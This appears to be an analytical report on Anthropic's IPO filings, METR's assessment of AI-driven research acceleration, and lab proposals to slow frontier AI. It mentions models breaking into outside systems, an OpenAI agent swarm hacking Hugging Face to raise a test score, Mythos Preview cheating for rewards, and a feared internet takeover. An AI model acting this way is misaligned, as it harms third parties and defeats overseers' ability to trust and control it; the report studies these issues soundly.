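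Anthropic gave investors a forecast about what would be safe, and it could change its mind if the forecast proved too pessimistic. IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026) described this as a promise to keep people involved for the foreseeable future, but the wording is weaker than that. The business plan that investors saw kept people in the loop and left Anthropic room to remove them later.

Anthropic's statements to the two audiences differ in an unexpected way:

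| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A chance of 10% to 25% (Amodei) | "Concerns have been raised" |
| Claude's share of the work | Over 80% of merged code, and the lead on about 26% of research and development | "a large and growing share" of code, and "increasingly" research |
| Timing of self-improvement | "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Future models may "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold |

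Anthropic was vaguer with investors about extinction and Claude's share of the work, but more definite about the timing. However, the acceleration threshold is much easier to reach than full recursive self-improvement, because it depends on how much AI speeds up progress, not on whether people are still involved.

Anthropic also warned that the loop could pass a flaw in today's models on to the next ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). In June, Favaro and Clark had used "compounding" to describe the speed of progress.

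### Why lawyers list every risk

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important to investors, or left out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the prospectus. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable but, unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

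Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and sued over a false statement after the price fell to $50. They could claim $33 a share unless Anthropic proved that something else had caused the fall. In the worst case, the claims could total roughly the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised.

A blog post carries much less legal risk for a company than a prospectus does. Investors can sue over a blog post under the general rule against securities fraud, but they have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that they relied on what it said.

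Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, companies that already trade on a stock exchange are generally not liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if they labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Congress excluded initial public offerings, presumably because investors have no public record against which to judge a newly listed company's forecasts.

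Anthropic therefore had to rely on an older legal doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Under it, courts may decide that an optimistic forecast was not misleading if the same document warned specifically about what went wrong. SEC rules also require a company to discuss the main factors that make its shares risky. Lawyers include almost every risk they can think of, because adding one takes only a few lines and leaving one out could cost billions of dollars.

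Exaggerating can also get a company into legal trouble. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges of "AI washing", or making false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' data to make its investment algorithms smarter. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so the rules against misleading investors already applied to what Anthropic told investors in its earlier funding rounds.

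The SEC could check what Delphia's and Nate's products did at the time. It would be much harder to prove that Anthropic was wrong to say its future models "may" reach a threshold. Anthropic still needs some basis for saying so, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a prospectus can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion.

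### What a risk factor is worth as evidence

A factual statement in Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence than the same statement in an essay, because even an honest mistake in a prospectus could be extremely expensive. This applies to its account of the four models that broke into outside systems and to its claim that Claude increasingly performs the company's research.

When Anthropic only says that something bad could happen, the prospectus is weaker evidence than the essay. Favaro and Clark had to choose what was worth a reader's attention. Lawyers include a danger whether or not they think it is likely. As an invented example, suppose they would list a danger with probability 0.95 if it was serious and 0.85 if it was remote. For a reader who began with a 20% belief that it was serious, Bayes' rule gives:

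(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%

In this report's first example, a warning that was good for business raised the same belief to 27%. The extinction sentence passes Azhar's test, but the test was too easy.

Investors learn more from a risk factor when the company admits that the risk has already occurred. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California allowed investors to sue Facebook because it had described the misuse of user data in its annual report as a possibility when it had already happened. Since then, lawyers have had good reason to check whether the risks a company describes as possible have already occurred.

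Anthropic changed one of these passages within a week. In the October filing, as Carpenter quotes it, the company wrote that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. In the November amendment, which IT之家 translated into Chinese, it said it had previously failed to notice promptly that its research had sped up a great deal.

This disclosure is probably the most informative thing Anthropic told investors about recursive self-improvement. It is a statement about the past, and if Anthropic had made it up, it would have invented a failure of its own monitoring. The disclosure also weakens Anthropic's earlier reassurances about the pace of progress, since the company now says it can miss a large change.

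IT之家 notes that sceptics would read the amendment differently, because a prospectus is also a promotional document and a model that can improve itself is an attractive promise. An investor might well take "we sped up more than we realised" as good news. But Anthropic had a strong legal reason to correct the passage whether or not doing so helped sell shares.

The forecast in the same amendment is weaker evidence. Anthropic based it on internal estimates of future models and said none of its current models had crossed the threshold. Hunt points out that Anthropic did not give the evidence for these estimates. On 10 November, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, again because of what it expected from future models.

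### The money at stake

Mowshowitz and other commentators took these figures from the filings:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Net loss, first nine months of 2026 | $104 billion |
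| Cash and short-term investments, end of June | $131 billion |

Most of Anthropic's net losses did not involve money leaving the company. Anthropic had raised funds by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. That increase made up $72.4 billion of the first-half net loss, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) points out that the operating loss was smaller than the $1.1 billion Anthropic earned in interest on its cash.

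Growth was slowing. Revenue rose by about 144% between the first and second quarters but by only about 47% between the second and third.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. 虎嗅网 put its commitments for computing services and leases at over $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Mills put the total for computing at $750 billion, Mowshowitz at about $800 billion, and The Register, after the November amendment, at nearly $1 trillion. Even $750 billion is about 11 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

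Anthropic therefore needs revenue to keep growing very fast, and better models are its most obvious way to achieve that. This is the strongest financial reason to distrust its forecasts about RSI. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. That overstates the case, because a company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year can attract investors without promising superintelligence. But at the offer price, buyers paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and they would hardly have paid that much if they expected Claude to stop improving.

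Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the listing, according to Garfinkle's *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (2026). On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale raised more than any previous initial public offering, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

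Trading began the next day at $111.50, which briefly made Anthropic worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

Ninety-four pages of warnings plainly did not deter investors, but it is harder to say whether the warnings about recursive self-improvement attracted any. Anthropic added its new passages on the subject in the same amendment as its third-quarter results, so nobody can separate investors' reactions to the two.

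Mills expects pressure from shareholders to clash with Anthropic's safety commitments. New shareholders can't force faster development by voting, because the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters and a separate trust appoints most of the board. But new shareholders can sell their shares, which could lower the share price, and Anthropic will want a high one if it has to raise more money for its computing contracts.

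### The political cost

Anthropic also told investors that its advocacy on AI safety could bring political retaliation. If so, its public warnings are stronger evidence that it believes them, because making them puts the company at risk. But this risk factor, too, only describes what could happen, and the largest political penalty Anthropic has suffered so far was for something else.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan, Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful government uses of its models, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free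 speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic gave up government business by refusing, and it has kept to its position. That is good evidence that it means what it says about surveillance and weapons, but only slight evidence that it is sincere about RSI, which was not part of the dispute. It is no evidence that RSI is close.

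Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. This risk is more closely connected to RSI, because a government would have the most reason to take over Anthropic if it believed the company was about to build a system that could improve itself. Shareholders could then lose control of the technology that made their shares valuable.

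## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Three days after Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said AI was probably the main reason. METR had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, but this time it had spent eleven weeks going through the company's internal records. Every earlier figure for AI's effect on Anthropic's research had come from the company itself or from outsiders using what it chose to publish.

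### What METR could see

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR to do the work. METR was to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

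METR also saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try those models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, though METR got more than it had expected.

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a different part of the company's August report for METR.

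Anthropic removed nothing from that review but later removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had worked only from the risk report, while the November team had seen far more of the company's commercial secrets, so Anthropic had far more to remove.

### How an index of benchmarks can show a change of pace

The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index makes it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

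expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, and C is the model's position on the index.

This formula stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because each roughly halves the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, so a few badly written questions can now shift a model's position noticeably.

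To look for a change of pace, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19. The acceleration is the ratio of the two rates, 1.9. The earlier rate matters as much as the recent one, because if the models had been gaining 13.5 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.4.

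### What the index showed

Bot Mutiny lists METR's estimates, which all compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

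The 95% interval makes the main result look firmer than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the calculation. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published benchmark data are therefore compatible with both almost no change of pace and a near-tripling.

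METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its past progress look slower than it was and the recent change in pace look larger. In that case, 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make competitors' scores a poor guide to its progress.

Anthropic might also have made one unusually good model without the pace changing at all. In the invented example, a single jump of nine points on top of the usual ten would also give a gain of 19 points in a year. Telling the two apart requires later models, which would go back to gaining 10 points a year after a single jump but keep gaining 19 after a lasting change.

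Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after. Including the newer internal models makes that interpretation hard to sustain and raises the estimated acceleration from the roughly 1.7x in a recent Anthropic system card to 1.9x. Nobody outside the company could have made this correction, because those models were unreleased.

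Most of the METR team settled on about 2x after also considering the evidence Anthropic had redacted. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani, METR cautioned that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

An earlier study of public data partly supports that caution. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and labs can train models on the results. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that had not been a focus of recent training. The earlier data for WeirdML V2 covered only about a year, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change.

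### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Labs usually get better models by training them with more computing power, so the obvious alternative explanation for the steeper trend was that Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster. Steady growth would only have continued the old trend, since training compute had been growing during the earlier period too. METR had the company's internal figures on training compute, including a breakdown by type of training, and said it could "confidently" rule out faster growth as the explanation.

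Causes other than AI may also explain some of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is much less reliable than the index, because METR did not measure it and Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it.

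If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI on its own makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, also puts AI's contribution at 1.7x. The project publishes forecasts of AI development. If the 80% is right but the overall acceleration is between 1.3x and 3x, AI's contribution could be between about 1.2x and 2.4x.

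METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR's result therefore concerns people who work faster with AI, which is a long way from full recursive self-improvement.

METR also found nothing that seemed likely to stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power or data. This matters to the debate over whether AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. But, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the economists who disagree about this cannot use it.

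The result also falls short of the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic wrote about in June. The pace rose from 10 points a year to 19, but one comparison between two periods cannot show that it will keep rising.

### What a doubling implies about Anthropic's researchers

By Redwood's formula, researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) arrives at a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

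If training compute did not speed up, better algorithms must account for the whole gain. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress has to run this many times as fast as before:

(2 − (1 − s)) / s

This comes to 2.5 if algorithms normally contribute two thirds of progress, and 3 if they contribute half. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because some of the acceleration may not be due to AI.

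Cotra assumes that labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that gain, which is 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers have been using those up faster than before. Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she thinks the true figure could be much higher or lower.

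Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its developer trials support that caution. The agreement between 10 and 12 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because small changes to Cotra's assumptions would produce 5 or 20.

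These numbers cast doubt on Anthropic's April estimate that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40x. Six months later, METR judged that progress had doubled when staff were reporting an uplift of only 12x. If METR is right, Anthropic was probably wrong, whether it meant 40x as the true uplift or as what staff would report in a survey. The April poll and the Slack polls asked different people in different ways, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 12x and 40x.

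### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The April estimate had helped Anthropic conclude that it was below its acceleration threshold. In July the company adopted a new version of its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, reaching that version's threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

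Anthropic published its next risk report in August. It wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version METR received was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

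In its May review, METR had recommended that Anthropic report evidence that could warn of faster progress earlier than a staff survey could. The private August report contained some such indicators, and METR used the figures for one of them to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing its result as roughly two rather than less than two.

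Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted that the company thought the factor might already be above 2. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. The omission made the danger look more distant, as did the missing answer in the February survey.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani quote it.

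Anthropic had begun to change its position before METR published. The company was still evaluating the data when it warned investors on 2 November, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). On 6 November Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

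Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it, so Anthropic was entitled to rely on expectations. But this makes the August report harder to defend. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and its models were taking on more of its research every month, so it had good reason to expect to pass two soon. Anthropic could reply that in August it thought its estimate was probably too high. It has not published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to tell which new evidence changed its mind.

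As with its staff surveys, Anthropic gave the more reassuring account in a document that could restrict its own work, even though it had an estimate that would have made a dramatic headline. That choice doesn't fit well with the view that the labs' warnings are only marketing. But it also suited the company, because meeting the threshold would have committed it to more precautions.

### What readers have to take on trust

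METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

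Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This is believable, because if Anthropic has found better ways to train models, a description of how much each one helped would be valuable to OpenAI and Google. But a company that wanted to hide something could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive is behind the redactions.

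Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He is probably right, since most of the METR team reached a firmer conclusion than the index alone could justify. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. The check would not have changed the estimate of 2x, but it was among the most relevant things METR could have examined to judge Anthropic's sincerity. It would have tested whether the company devotes as much computing power to safety as one would expect from its warnings.

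METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. According to Bot Mutiny, a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also said that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's dependence on access is the more serious problem, because it will remain in future reviews. METR is funded by donations, so losing access to Anthropic would not bankrupt it, but it could no longer do this kind of work. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners alongside Anthropic, and says they have also given it access and free use of their models.

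It is unclear which conclusion would have pleased Anthropic. A finding that its AI was speeding up its research could have appealed to investors two weeks before the share sale. But METR also told those investors that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, and it complained in its opening lines about the redactions. An evaluator mainly trying to stay on good terms with Anthropic would have left out at least one of these points.

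Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Many insiders may believe in RSI because believers are more likely to join the labs, but that cannot explain why METR's staff found more acceleration than they expected.

Outside forecasters were surprised too. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. After METR's assessment, all of these forecasters thought AI that could replace a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They named the assessment as the biggest single reason for the change, so their new forecasts are not independent support for it. If METR's figure turns out to be 1.3, many of the forecasts that followed it will also be wrong.

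Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the unredacted version. Anthropic could also give a second evaluator the same access and have it make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Neither option would require publishing secrets, and the second would at least let readers see whether two teams with the same evidence reached the same number.

### What public models show

On 20 November METR published results that outsiders can check more easily, because they come from models anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

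To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it a large set of tasks that people have also done and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, though it may finish them much faster. It fails the other half, so the measure doesn't show that the model can be trusted with a day's work.

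In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

This is extremely fast, but it is not by itself evidence of acceleration. On this measure, a constant pace of progress produces a steady doubling time, just as it produces a straight line on AECI, and acceleration would shorten the doubling time. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes just under five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The current doubling time of 3.6 months is a little shorter, but METR changed the tasks during that period, so the difference could easily come from the measurement. The public results therefore confirm that models are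 improving quickly at checkable work, but the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled still depends on its internal data.

The update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers considered none of them useful.

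Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the move to more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said much more work was needed. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap may not last.

The model's failure to design a useful evaluation is more relevant to full RSI than the 27 hours. A system that builds its own successor has to decide what to measure and recognise whether the successor is better, and designing an evaluation requires both. METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and may be demanding judges, but they also had every reason to want a model that could do that work for them.

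## Calls for a slowdown and for regulation

Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in 2026, and both have supported or opposed particular laws. If they believe their own warnings, they should want limits that bind themselves as well as their rivals, but if they are using the warnings to shut out competition, they should want rules that only large companies can afford.

### Anthropic: from a pause to a speed limit

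Anthropic argued in its June essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported.

Anthropic set conditions for slowing down. In a passage that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, it said that labs would first need a way to verify that others around the world had slowed down and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. If that existed, Anthropic said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to take part. Anthropic promised to research the verification systems.

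Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone was that rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The company had already acted on this reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed on. The promise might have forced Anthropic to stop alone, whereas the pause it offered four months later depended on terms that nobody could yet meet. The two decisions are consistent, but together they left the company less constrained than before.

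The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" to propose a pause while billions of dollars were coming in, since that revenue would continue. But Anthropic would also still have enormous computing bills, which it needs fast growth to pay. A pause might protect its position if it were short, but could ruin the company if it went on for long.

Over the weekend of 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable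 swarm could take over much of the internet.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) had objected in June that campaigners demanded a pause in 2023 and humanity has survived since. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but his reason is that the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, so an extra year or two to do so would be useful.

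Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Amodei said some of the coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

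In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, Anthropic had wanted the world to have that option. Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the general pace of progress, and speed limits to prevent full RSI. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but only Anthropic can say whether that condition has been met.

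The November position is milder than the June offer, but it commits Anthropic to more. American legislation could bind the company without China's agreement, so there is a realistic chance that Anthropic would have to follow the rules it asked for.

### OpenAI: a ceiling on capability

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and later that labs "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Altman said the company had helped word. Paul Roetzer of SmarterX, which trains businesses to use AI, replied, "You're asking the government to save you from yourself."

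In a September essay quoted by Axios, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He also defended OpenAI's focus on RSI, so like Amodei he considers the race dangerous but does not intend to drop out of it alone.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more definite proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it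 was vastly beyond their understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They named no outside verifier or government overseer, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out. A limit also needs a unit of measurement, and Pachocki had suggested one eight days earlier.

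### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose that a model reads three tokens, and that it had given the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is:

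(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in loss can accompany very large differences in ability.

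Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This is some of the first public evidence of acceleration inside OpenAI, but the loss figures alone don't separate the effect of AI-assisted research from that of larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

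Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

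His main objection is that loss describes a model only after pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it far more capable without changing the loss of the model they started from. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's capability index, AECI, and the Japanese site oaoage lists some of his figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
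| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among labs not to go below a loss of 0.90 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

Kaplan also warned that labs could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. He thought a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat to get them, as Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's speed test.

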